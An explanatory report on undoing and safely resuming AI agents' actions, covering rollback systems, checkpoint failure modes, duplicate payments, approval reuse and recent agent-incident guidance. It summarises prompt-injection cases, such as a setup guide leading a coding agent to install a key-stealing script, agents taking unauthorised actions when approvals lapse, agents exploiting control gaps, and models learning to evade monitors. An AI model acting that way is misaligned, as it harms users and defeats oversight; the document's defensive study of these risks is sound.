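*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to workflows that several agents share. According to Kang and colleagues, a language model writes the compensations while it builds the workflow, and the system runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. People therefore don't have to write the compensations by hand. But a compensation runs only after something else has failed, so a mistake in one could go unnoticed until it is needed. SagaLLM also stores the information each compensation will need, rather than relying on an agent's context to hold it.

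*STRATUS*, presented at a 2025 conference, repairs faults in cloud computing services. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and can reverse them. The system acts in limited batches and keeps or reverses each one based on a numerical measure of how badly the service is failing. This suits cloud services, which report errors and delays, but it would suit the invoice agent less well, because a payment to the wrong account doesn't register as a fault in any system.

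Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, combine machine checkpoints with compensation. Programs and files run in a sandbox that the system can copy, and calls to outside services go through a proxy. The prototype's proxy handles databases. When the agent marks Harlow's ledger entry as paid, the proxy would do three things in one database transaction:

1. Save the current row, which has the status "unpaid".
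2. Run the agent's command.
3. Record which rows the command affected.

To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox, undoes the database changes in reverse order, restores the files and restarts the programs. It blocks any call to an outside service that it can't compensate. That would rule out instant payments, so the invoice agent could use Planarian for the ledger but not for its main job.

Planarian deliberately leaves the agent's context unchanged and adds a note about the rollback and the earlier attempt. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context along with the environment, but also passes on information from previous attempts. Either method might help in the 56 runs where a restored agent would have repeated its plan. After an attack, though, keeping the old context could also keep the attacker's text.

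Sun and colleagues divide an agent's work into cycles of exploring, acting and checking, and make the results of a cycle available to later steps only if the check succeeds. They built a version for data analysis. It looks for program errors, asks a model to criticise the work, and tests whether the model's decisions rest on evidence. For that test, it calculates the model's confidence in a piece of code from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to each token, or word fragment:

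confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The system calculates confidence in the code with and without the evidence in the context. If the evidence barely changes that confidence, the code probably isn't based on the evidence, and the agent tries again. Each retry leaves the failed attempt's files and notes out of the accepted workspace, so undoing an attempt mostly means ignoring discarded work.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) holds back effects at the edge of an isolated machine. A written policy releases or refuses most of them immediately. For the rest, Kairos lets the agent continue as if the action had worked, and a model or a person decides later. In one example, a misleading setup guide leads a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Kairos can't determine from the policy whether the script is harmless, so it keeps the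 script in a temporary copy of the project. When the script runs and tries to send out a secret key, the policy blocks the transfer. The deciding model then discards the script based on this evidence.

Kairos can hold a request only if the agent can continue without the real response. It could hold the confirmation to Harlow, but it would have to decide on the payment before sending it, because the agent needs the bank's transaction number for the ledger.

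| | Who writes the compensation | When effects become visible | What triggers an abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model, while building the workflow | As each step finishes | A failure in the workflow |
| STRATUS | An undo agent works from its stack of actions | Immediately | The measure of severity |
| Agentic Transaction | Developers of reusable skills. Otherwise, the system discards the failed attempt | After validation | Errors, criticism from a model or weak evidence |
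| Kairos | Nobody, because it discards held effects | When the policy, a model or a person releases them | A refusal by any of these |
| Planarian | The proxy, using rules for each service | Immediately | A request from the user, scaffold or agent |

### What the experiments measured

In Planarian's most striking result, an agent that could retry a Mario video game from saved points scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. Saved games help human players too, so this mainly shows that agents can use them. The results on time overhead are more relevant to companies. Managing state added 1% to 3% to the time taken by system and database administration tasks, including a test that required undoing an agent's changes to a remote database.

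On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. A stricter version that refused every uncertain action, instead of holding back its effects, stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The tests measured resistance to attackers. An agent's own mistakes may be harder to catch because they don't come from a suspicious source.

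Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement over leading agents, including Claude Code, but call their experiments preliminary. The benchmarks measure how well the agent analyses data, so they don't test whether it could take back an email or a payment.

Alongside POLAR, Kang and colleagues tested a simplified safeguard based on SagaLLM's list of compensations. In their published scores, the safeguard raised the average task reward in 7 of 18 combinations of model and domain. The strongest model did worse with it in all three domains, and that model's reward in retail fell from 0.383 to 0.193. The complete SagaLLM might do better than this simplified version.

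None of these figures measures how often an outside service would accept a compensating action. For a company that sends payments, that rate probably matters more than how quickly it can restore a sandbox.

### When the simple reversal fails

By the time Harlow calls on 6 May, the agent may have made 200 other payments. Compensating everything since 14 April would disturb all of them to correct one. *SagaLLM* avoids this with a graph of dependencies, in which each entry has the form

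(oᵢ, oⱼ, cᵢⱼ)

and means that operation oⱼ depends on operation oᵢ under condition cᵢⱼ. Starting from the bad payment, software follows these links to everything that depends on it. It might find the "paid" mark in the ledger, the email to Harlow and the April spending report. The report depends on the payment only if it lists amounts by supplier, which is the kind of fact that the condition records. The company then compensates those items, latest first, and leaves the other 200 payments alone.

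The graph contains only recorded links, so if the finance manager used the April report to set a budget, software won't trace the error to that budget. Rollback also has to remove the false note from the agent's memory, along with anything derived from it.

Other people and agents may have changed the same records. Restoring a saved copy would then erase their changes too, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's file test. Guo and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that nobody else can alter the part of the service that the agent uses. A company whose agents and clerks share a ledger can't assume that. Its undo software should first check that the record still has the value the agent left, and alert a person if it doesn't.

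Even if nobody changes the record, someone may have relied on it. A second agent that saw the invoice marked as paid might have released the next order to Harlow. Sun and colleagues propose giving agents separate copies of the workspace and merging their changes later. They also point out that conflicts are often impossible to predict, because agents discover which resources they need as they work. Separate copies don't exist for a bank balance or a shared mailbox.

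A compensation can fail. If a workflow needs six compensations and each independently has a 95% chance of working, the chance that all six work is about 74% (0.95^6). The company can retry after a temporary fault, but it first has to check whether the earlier attempt went through, or it might refund a customer twice. If the recipient's bank refuses to return Harlow's money, retrying won't help, and a person has to handle the case. The remaining compensations shouldn't run automatically, because cancelling the ledger entry would hide an unresolved loss.

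Finally, the agent may no longer have permission to undo what it did. Its access to a supplier's website might have expired, the refund period might have ended, or a manager might have reduced its authority after discovering the error. Permission to send a payment doesn't necessarily include permission to dispute one. SagaLLM stores the requirements for a compensation, so the company can see what access it needs, but doesn't provide that access. The company could give an employee a separate recovery account and record the deadline for undoing each action when the agent takes it. If the company instead left the agent's own permissions in place for months, an attacker could use them too.

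### How far rollback is supported

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on how agents write, use and repair stored state, and call rollback "the rarest capability". The works are a selection of research on persistent agents, so the finding doesn't show how many commercial products offer an undo button. Ding and colleagues also argue that existing benchmarks can't score governance tasks such as recovery. Buyers therefore can't look up a recovery score as they can a coding score. The survey proposes a test that examines changes to an agent's stored state as well as the quality of its answers.

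Guo and colleagues compared nine existing systems, including LangChain (which makes LangGraph), E2B and SagaLLM. None fully coordinated the recovery of local files and programs with the recovery of outside services, and only two did so partially. Guo and colleagues developed a rival system, but their comparison is consistent with the checkpoint designs described above.

Companies seem to need rollback often, but the best-known figure is weaker than it looks because it comes from a vendor and has been reported in two different ways. In May 2026, a polling company surveyed just over 400 technology managers for Kore.ai, which sells software for building and governing agents. Kore.ai's press release, *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026), says that 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. But *The Kore.ai Agent Productivity Index 2026*, the company's page about the same survey, says that 79%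 of consequential autonomous actions needed manual reversal, and *Are your AI agents production-ready?* (2026) repeats that version.

The two claims are very different. A company whose agents took 10,000 consequential actions and reversed one would count towards the 79% in the press release. The press release is the more believable version, because few companies would keep their agents running if four out of five such actions needed reversal.

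The two pages also give different company sizes, at least 2,000 employees in the press release and 1,001 to 5,000 on the other page. The stated margin of error is 3 percentage points, but a random sample of 408 people would have a maximum margin of about 4.9. The survey supports the claim that many large companies using agents have had to reverse something, but it doesn't establish how often.

Full recovery took one to four hours for 46% of respondents and longer for 30%. Respondents could only report failures that someone had noticed.

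### Running a recovery drill

A company can find out what it could undo by practising on a copy of the agent's environment, with a test bank and test mailboxes:

1. Let the agent process a few weeks' worth of sample invoices, with a false supplier note near the beginning.
2. Add some obstacles. The test bank could refuse a refund, a clerk could edit one of the affected records, and one of the agent's passwords could expire.
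3. Report the wrong payment to the staff who would deal with a real one, without telling them the cause.
4. Have them stop the agent, trace the affected actions, restore a checkpoint and run the compensations.
5. End the drill when the ledger agrees with the test bank and the agent can safely process a new invoice.

The drill produces two measures. *Time to restore* runs from the report of the problem to the end of step 5. It should include the tracing and checking, which may take far longer than loading a checkpoint. *Work lost* is the valid work that the company has to redo:

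work lost = valid work since the last clean checkpoint − work recoverable from records

Planners of conventional disaster recovery set targets for similar measures, called the recovery time objective and the recovery point objective.

Even with a checkpoint every night, a company can lose much more than a day's work, because it has to return to the last checkpoint made before the error. The false note about Harlow dates from 12 March, so on 6 May the last clean checkpoint is eight weeks old. At ten invoices per working day, the agent has processed about 400 since then. If the company can rebuild 390 of them from the action log and the bank's records, it has to redo 10, but without a usable log it has to redo or check all 400.

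The clean checkpoint must also still exist. Wu and colleagues report that LangGraph, Cline and E2B set no default limit on how long they keep checkpoints. Hermes, another agent in their study, keeps at most 20 per project by default and skips files larger than 10 megabytes. An agent with that limit that makes 20 checkpoints a day would have overwritten the March checkpoint about a day after making it.

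Staff should also list every effect they couldn't undo, such as the refused refund. The company needs an approval, a delay or a spending limit in place before the actions that cause these effects, since practising the recovery won't bring the money back.

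## Resuming safely after a rollback

A checkpoint can be an exact copy of an agent's earlier state and still be unsafe to resume from. The restored agent acts on what was true when the software saved the checkpoint, but the bank, the mailbox and sometimes the agent's own files have changed since. Before the company restarts the invoice agent, it has to check that the agent's saved decisions and approvals still hold.

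### What a restored system contains

Wu and colleagues model an agent system as a set of parts that change independently, such as the conversation, the workflow's progress, the files and any running programs. A checkpoint covers some of these parts, and the line around them is its *recovery boundary*. After a rollback at time t, the agent resumes from

saved state of the covered parts + current state of the other parts + outside world at time t

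These three pieces usually come from different moments. A part outside the boundary may be newer than the checkpoint because it kept running, or older because it restarted from scratch. The boundary never includes the outside world, so even a snapshot of the whole machine doesn't solve this problem.

*Execution continuity* is the requirement that the states, decisions, assumptions and effects carried across a recovery fit together in one valid history. A rollback can violate it by combining states that could never have existed together. It can also restore a state that is valid in itself but allows a step that would be impossible in an uninterrupted run, such as a second payment when only one was approved.

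### A clean scan attached to infected files

Suppose a coding agent has to remove malware from a project before releasing it. Hermes, one of the agents in the study, saves the project's files just before the agent changes them:

| Moment | Files | Scan result the agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes saves a checkpoint | Infected | None |
| The agent cleans and scans the files | Clean | Passed |
| A user restores the checkpoint | Infected | Passed |

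A Hermes rollback restores the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, so an earlier scan result can remain there even if it no longer matches the files. In the demonstration, the agent then released the infected project as verified. The scan was genuine and nobody had tampered with the checkpoint. An attacker had influenced the agent's instructions, but a developer who rolled back for an ordinary reason could create the same mismatch.

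One remedy is to store each scan result with a fingerprint of the files it covers. Before a release, ordinary software recomputes the fingerprint and requires a new scan if it has changed.

### Five ways to break continuity

Wu and colleagues identify five failure modes. None of them requires a corrupted checkpoint.

- **Incomplete internal coverage:** the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. For example, an agent's saved state lists a deployment file as validated, but the file is in a temporary folder that the checkpoint doesn't cover. After a crash, the system rebuilds the folder from a template, and the agent deploys a file that nobody has validated.
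- **Inconsistent checkpoint state:** the checkpoint covers the right parts but combines different moments. If the conversation dates from after a security fix and the files from before it, the agent may submit the vulnerable version as tested.
- **External mismatch:** the saved state relies on an outside fact that has changed. A restored list of recipients might include an employee who has since left, and the agent would send confidential documents to that person.
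- **Unbound nondeterministic replay:** the agent repeats a step and gets a different result. Suppose a release test runs a random sample of checks, finds a defect, and crashes before saving the result. On the second attempt, the sample may miss the defect and the release goes ahead.
- **Unrecorded external effects:** an action has taken effect, but the restored agent has no record of it. An agent that requests a new cloud password and crashes before noting it will request another, leaving the first one active and untracked.

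The demonstration on the coding agent Cline showed an external mismatch. The user had authorised a forwarding rule for a test mailbox. Cline restored the task to the point before it created the rule, but the mail service still had the user's real mailbox selected. When Cline repeated the step, the service began forwarding email from the real mailbox.

Naming the mailbox in the request would have prevented this. Vague references are common in agents' saved state. The team counted 1,357 across all its test runs, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". After a rollback, these words refer to a different time or situation, so a checkpoint should store the actual date, account or file version.

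### How often the failures occurred

The researchers tested five of the 12 systems they had examined on 347 tasks each, for a total of 1,735 runs. The tasks came from TerminalBench (241 tasks, covering command-line work) and AgentBench (106 tasks, covering operating systems, databases and a simulated household). Software reconstructed what each run depended on and flagged possible failures. It then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, using the system's own recovery mechanism, to see whether those failures happened.

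The table shows the share of each system's 347 runs that had each failure, calculated from the published counts. CrewAI is a framework for teams of agents.

| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
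| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

Wu and colleagues also checked every case by hand. The software found 99.9% of all real failures, and 98.7% of the failures it reported were real, although it missed one in ten of the unrecorded effects. They built attacks from 30 of the confirmed failures, and all 30 worked.

The study counted a mismatch as relevant to security if it could change the outcome of the task. That is a broad test, so these rates don't mean that two thirds of rollbacks cause damage. Divergent replay, for example, required only that one of three repeat attempts produce a different result that mattered to the task. For the 30 attacks, the study also assumed that the attacker could supply instructions for the agent to follow.

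The systems save checkpoints at different times, so the table doesn't rank their security either. CrewAI had no external mismatches because its checkpoints came before the agent had relied on anything external. The zeros for E2B are more informative because its snapshots capture a sandbox's files and memory together, so the two can't come from different moments.

The figures in the last column are probably far too low for the invoice agent. Few of the benchmark tasks changed anything outside the test machine, whereas every payment the invoice agent makes does. When the team deliberately interrupted workflows between the action and the save, recovery repeated or skipped most such changes.

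### One approval and two payments

The LangGraph agent described earlier could pay twice because paying and fetching the receipt formed a single step, which had to finish before LangGraph saved a checkpoint. With Harlow's invoice, the failure looks like this:

| Moment | Saved state | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves the payment | Approved, not paid | $0 |
| The bank pays, but no receipt arrives | Approved, not paid | $4,180 |
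| LangGraph restores the checkpoint | Approved, not paid | $4,180 |
| The agent repeats the step | Paid | $8,360 |

Saving the result promptly would help but may not be enough. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five agent frameworks resume an interrupted run. Contrary to its documentation, LangGraph reran a finished task after a crash, even though it had saved the task's result.

A framework's records can also fail to show that an action was repeated. After a crash, CrewAI repeated a completed step but rebuilt its totals from the beginning, so its saved state showed the correct total even though the step had run twice. If the step had been a payment, the duplicate would appear only in the bank's records.

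### Giving a retry the same key

An *idempotency key* lets a service recognise a repeated request. The caller attaches the key to the request. The service carries out the request and stores the key with the response. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored response without acting again.

This works only if the retry has the same key. Ordinary software can ensure that by sending an identical request, but a language model may write a different key. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank and create its own reference for each transfer. After a rollback, the agent created a different reference, so the bank treated the second transfer as new. This happened in all 10 runs with a rollback and in none of the 10 without one.

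Turning off the model's deliberate randomness isn't a reliable fix, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output. Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about keys computed from the request, since the model may word the retry differently. The scaffold should therefore build the key from the company's records:

| Source of the key | First attempt | After the rollback | Result |
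|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the model's description | "Harlow Packaging, invoice 2291" | "Invoice 2291 from Harlow" | The keys differ, so the bank pays twice |
| Ledger entry and approval number | 5521-A1 | 5521-A1 | The keys match, so the bank returns the first result |

The key includes the approval number because the company sometimes has a good reason to pay the same invoice again. After the payment to account 8830, the company still owes Harlow $4,180. A key based only on the ledger entry would make the bank return the old result, and Harlow would get nothing. A clerk's new approval creates a new key, 5521-A2, so the correct payment can go through.

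Keys also work only if the bank supports them and keeps them until the retry. Otherwise, the scaffold has to search the bank's transactions before paying.

### Approvals that work more than once

A rollback can also restore an approval that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, then rolls the agent back and uses the same approval to delete another customer's. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine accepts it again. In their tests, such a service accepted both attempts at reuse, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

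An approval can also be used more than once without a rollback. Khan had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph workflow at nearly the same time. In 400 trials, each with one approval, the approved action ran 2,628 times. With 16 processes starting together, the action ran 16 times in every trial.

The approval stayed usable until the approved step finished, so a slow model call leaves more time for duplicates. LangGraph ignored a second copy that arrived after the run had finished, so a developer who tests one request at a time wouldn't find the problem.

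LangGraph also reused the first answer when someone returned to an earlier approval and gave a different one. This happened in all 80 runs with two Claude models. If a clerk went back to change a "yes" to a "no", the payment could therefore go out again.

A second answer may be an accidental copy, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request to run the step again, which it should carry out. Khan proves that no framework can always handle both correctly if the two messages look identical. The message therefore needs a marker that identifies a deliberate retry.

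### Comparing the remedies

The proposed remedies intervene at different points between the decision to roll back and the next outside effect.

Before a rollback, *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks whether later work already depends on the step the agent wants to undo. In the paper's example, an agent finds meeting times, sends invitations, and then learns that it used an outdated calendar. Redoing only the search would leave invitations for a time that may no longer be available, so DART blocks this rollback and reruns the whole task.

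DART allowed 35 of 47 test recoveries and blocked the other 12. None of the 35 proved unsafe, but the true rate of unsafe recoveries among those it allows could still be as high as about 8%. Yang and colleagues treat rerunning the whole task as always safe, which seems wrong for an agent that sends payments, because the rerun could send them again. DART also relies on people to define each step's safe restore points. It responds only to visible failures, so it would not respond to the wrong payment to account 8830, which looked like a success.

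**When the framework resumes.** Khan sets out six properties that a framework should guarantee:

- It continues from the recorded point.
- It runs each effect at most once, unless someone deliberately requests another attempt.
- It respects a new answer when someone deliberately retries.
- It refuses to save invalid state.
- It lets each approval be used only once.
- It makes the same recovery decision from the same records.

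No two of the five frameworks behaved alike. After a crash in the middle of a step, pydantic-graph avoided repeating work only because it couldn't resume at all, so resuming safely also requires being able to finish the run. REMIT, Khan's add-on for LangGraph, has an optional setting that, before an approved step starts, records in a shared database that the approval has been used. In Khan's tests, this setting let one process continue and refused the others every time.

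ACRFence would work at the tool call, using a log of irreversible actions kept outside the agent. After a rollback, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call repeated a logged action, ACRFence would return the old response. If it differed in a way that mattered, such as a new recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone deliberately started a new branch. Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested this yet. The comparison could also be hard to get right, since two genuine invoices from Harlow might both be for $4,180.

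*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the receiving service check authority in the same indivisible operation that makes the effect permanent, so that nothing can change between the check and the effect. The paper's system, CommitGate, requires a live approval for the exact action and confirms that the facts behind the approval are still current.

The same approval has to meet every condition. Suppose a clerk approves a payment while Harlow's registered account ends in 4471. The registered account then changes to one ending in 8830, and a second clerk approves that account but later withdraws the approval. Software that checks separately for a live approval and for one that matches the current account would find both, although no live approval covers a payment to 8830.

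A restored agent may not know about changes like these. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the agents' instructions allowed an action only while its approval and conditions still held. When either changed without notice, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took an unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a timely notice, the numbers fell to 1 and 0. The two weakest models still took 10 and 15 unauthorised actions after a notice, so a notice can't replace the check.

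| Remedy | What it prevents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| DART | Undoing a step that later work depends on | Rerunning the whole task can repeat outside effects |
| REMIT | Several processes using one approval | The approval check is optional, and the service may still need a key |
| ACRFence | Repeated or altered actions after a rollback | Nobody has built it, and its model could misjudge a call |
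| CommitGate | Actions whose authority has lapsed | It doesn't manage recovery, and approvals are single-use only if the policy requires it |

For payments, the strongest combination is an idempotency key from the company's records and a final check of authority where the payment takes effect. Both work even if the restored agent makes a bad decision. The bank has to support the key, but the company can run the authority check itself if every payment passes through a gateway it controls.

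### Checklist before resuming

The company should keep the agent stopped while it works through these checks:

1. **Pending effects.** Use the action log to list every outside action since the checkpoint, and look each one up at the service that received it. Add completed actions to the agent's restored state. The agent can repeat an action only if the service confirms that it never happened. If the service can't tell, a person should decide.
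2. **Used approvals.** Cancel every approval the agent has already acted on, using a record that the rollback doesn't change. Ask for a new approval if the amount, the account or the facts behind the old one have changed.
3. **Changed files and records.** Compare the current versions with those the agent relied on, and repeat any scan or test that covered a different version. Replace words such as "now" and "current account" with actual values.
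4. **Expired credentials.** Confirm that the agent's passwords and access keys still work and that it should still have them. A restore can bring back access that someone has withdrawn. Also look for new credentials that the agent created after the checkpoint, because the restored agent won't know about them.
5. **The original cause.** Confirm that the restored context, summaries and memory no longer contain whatever caused the error, such as the March email or anything the agent derived from it. The company also has to correct the plan or instruction behind the error, or the agent may repeat it.

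Adding a warning to the restored context may not be enough for the last item. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents had evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. If the company can't rule out the original cause, it should restart the agent without the payment tool and have it prepare drafts for a clerk.

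## What standards and guidance require, and what they could add

Very little of the official advice on securing AI agents is binding, and most of it sets goals without giving a way to check whether a company has met them. The guidance is most specific about limiting an agent's access and monitoring its actions. Companies mostly have to write their own requirements for undoing an agent's actions or tracking where its information came from.

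### Why US documents now say "super intelligence"

An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term refers to the same kind of systems as the old one, not more powerful ones, so an "SI agent" in a document from October 2026 is what NIST called an "AI agent" in January. Documents issued before the order keep their old wording.

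### The current documents and their legal force

NIST's January 2026 request for information contains 24 questions and imposes no requirements. NIST asked respondents with limited time to prioritise nine of them, including one about "undoes, rollbacks, or negations". Anthropic skipped that question but answered three of the other four in the same part of the request, and it discussed irreversible actions elsewhere.

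NIST summarized the replies in AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. They also agreed that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. The summary reports opinions and doesn't set any rules.

NIST's planned *overlays* could have more force. Federal agencies have to use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts those controls to one kind of system. NIST plans five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. In October 2026, the only outline it listed was for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications.

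On 27 October, NIST published ten principles, or *tenets*, for agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current technology can't fully meet every tenet, and plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples.

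Earlier in October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for incidents in which an agent oversteps its task. The practices are the most detailed US guidance on recovering from such an incident, but the agencies wrote them mainly for laboratories that train and test very capable agents.

In April, the security agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the advice covers critical infrastructure and defence, and recommends introducing agents gradually and reassessing them as threats change. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, includes memory and context poisoning in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

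Only the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties directly. Providers of *high-risk* systems must build in automatic logging, and the people overseeing such a system must be able to override or reverse its output and stop it safely. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not paying suppliers, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent.

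| Document | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's request and AI 800-5 | Comments closed on 9 March 2026, and NIST has published the summary | None |
| SP 800-53 overlays for agents | Planned | None yet |
| Identity tenets | Published on NIST's blog, with a practice guide to follow | Voluntary |
| October incident practices | Published on 16 October 2026 | Voluntary |
| Joint guidance from five countries | Published on 30 April 2026 | Advisory |
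| OWASP's agentic list | Published in December 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Binding |

### What a company could actually test

A goal such as "monitor agents rigorously" gives an auditor nothing to check. "The agent cannot write to its own log" does, because the auditor can log in with the agent's credentials and try. The next table separates the two:

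| | Stated goals | Requirements that someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | EU AI Act: the overseer can reverse a system's output. October practices: rebuild the agent from verified copies | October practices: before a restart, confirm that shutdown mechanisms work and that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Monitoring | Joint guidance: rigorous monitoring and human oversight | October practices: agents can't reach monitors or logs. EU AI Act: logs kept for six months |
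| Context integrity | NIST's identity project: keep the origin of prompts and data. OWASP: guard against memory and context poisoning | Identity tenets: fixed rules decide what the agent may access, whatever the model tries to do |

The testable requirements for rollback cover the agent and its controls, but not the agent's effects on other people. A laboratory could rebuild its agent, pass every check and restart it while a supplier's $4,180 was still in a stranger's account. The EU's wording comes closer to covering these effects because it mentions reversing an output, but it gives companies no guidance on outputs that can't be reversed.

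The test for context integrity is similarly narrow. Fixed access rules stop an email from giving the agent new permissions, but the agent can still use its existing permissions to send money to a false account number unless the rules also cover where the number came from.

### When an authorised agent causes harm

Anthropic argues that NIST's incident guidance, SP 800-61, has no category for an agent that causes harm while working normally and within its permissions. The guidance's definition of an incident, taken from the federal law on information security, covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". But an agent that passes on a message through a calendar invitation has authority to use the calendar, and one that works out salaries from shared documents has permission to read them all.

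All seven example incidents in SP 800-61 begin with "an attacker", and Anthropic found similar limits in other NIST documents. The guidance on attacks against machine learning excludes failures caused by design flaws, and the guidance on misuse excludes accidents. A 2024 draft of NIST's guidance on generative AI listed mis-specified goals as a risk, but the final version dropped that risk.

The gap is narrower than Anthropic suggests, because the legal definition also covers violations of security policies and acceptable-use policies. If the company has a written rule against agents inferring salaries, the agent's violation can count as an incident even though it had permission to read the documents. This doesn't help with the agent that deleted too many emails, because its user had asked for a deletion and no policy distinguished the two readings of the request.

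NIST seems to accept that its guidance needs extending. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering two parts for a new SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST's report on a workshop in May warns that conventional incident procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

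The October practices already define an *SI control incident* without requiring unauthorised access. It occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The agencies also define a *near-miss* as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The salary example would probably qualify as a control incident if the harm were significant, since the company had barred the agent from the human-resources system. So would the calendar message, because the company had withheld email. The deletion is a doubtful case because the company had set no limit for the agent to break.

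### What the October practices cover

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices across five stages:

- **Prepare.** Give agents the least access they need, use disposable machines and restrict network connections to an approved list. Assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in these controls.
- **Detect.** Monitor the model, the scaffold, the host machine and the network. Plant *canaries*, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes where it shouldn't, and attack the monitors to test them.
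- **Respond.** Stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence, including tool calls that the controls rejected. Have people verify the main facts and cross-check them with models from a different family.
- **Recover.** Rebuild from verified copies, repair the weaknesses the agent used and test the controls before restarting. Record who accepted the remaining risk.
- **Report.** Notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, meet legal reporting duties and voluntarily share details with CAISSI and the NSA.

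The recovery stage also includes a precaution for incidents during training. The repair shouldn't reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make it harder to detect. A developer who simply penalised every run in which a monitor raised an alarm might teach the model to evade the monitor.

NIST, NSA and CISA ask senior leaders to approve the risk before a training run, test or deployment starts or resumes. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says operators should also have independent outside auditors assess their controls. These steps suit an AI laboratory better than a company that uses one agent to process invoices.

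### What critics think is missing

The executive from the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, criticises the practices for leaving prompt injection out of the definition of a control incident and identity records out of the layers to monitor. The executive also objects that the practices are written for laboratories, even though other organisations suffer much of the harm.

The agencies exclude prompt injection because they count an action as instructed if an attacker directed it. Such an attack can still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so existing guidance covers it. But incident responders often can't tell at first whether an attacker was involved. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article in which an expert at BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, makes the same point. Investigators start with an identity, its permissions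 and a list of actions, but they usually don't know why the agent acted.

Even after finding the fake email, the company might struggle to classify the Harlow payment, because the email contained false information but never told the agent to pay anyone. Whatever the cause, the first steps are to stop the payments, save the records and trace the account number. A standard could require these steps after any harmful action by an agent and leave classification until later.

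The criticism about identity records is mostly right. The practices list the model, scaffold, host and network as layers to monitor, but a deployed agent also acts through access tokens and service accounts, whose logs it often can't reach. The practices do call for operators to limit access and revoke credentials, which the BeyondTrust expert considers the strongest part of the document. Adding a practice on monitoring identity logs would close the gap without changing the rest.

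The Mitiga executive, whose company works in this field, counts roughly 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. He estimates the total at more than 80. The practices call for laboratories to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them, but give victims little guidance on what to do next. The executive also makes a point that doesn't depend on his numbers: a laboratory can revoke only the credentials it controls, so a victim has to find and cancel the tokens in its own systems.

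### Effect labels and undo handles

A standard could require every tool that changes something to describe its effect and how to undo it. For a payment tool, the description might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Effect | Hard to recover, because only the recipient can return the money |
| Retry key | Accepts a key from the caller and recognises it for 30 days |
| Undo handle | Request a return, quoting the transaction number |
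| Who can undo it | An employee with permission to dispute payments |
| Possible remaining loss | The full amount |

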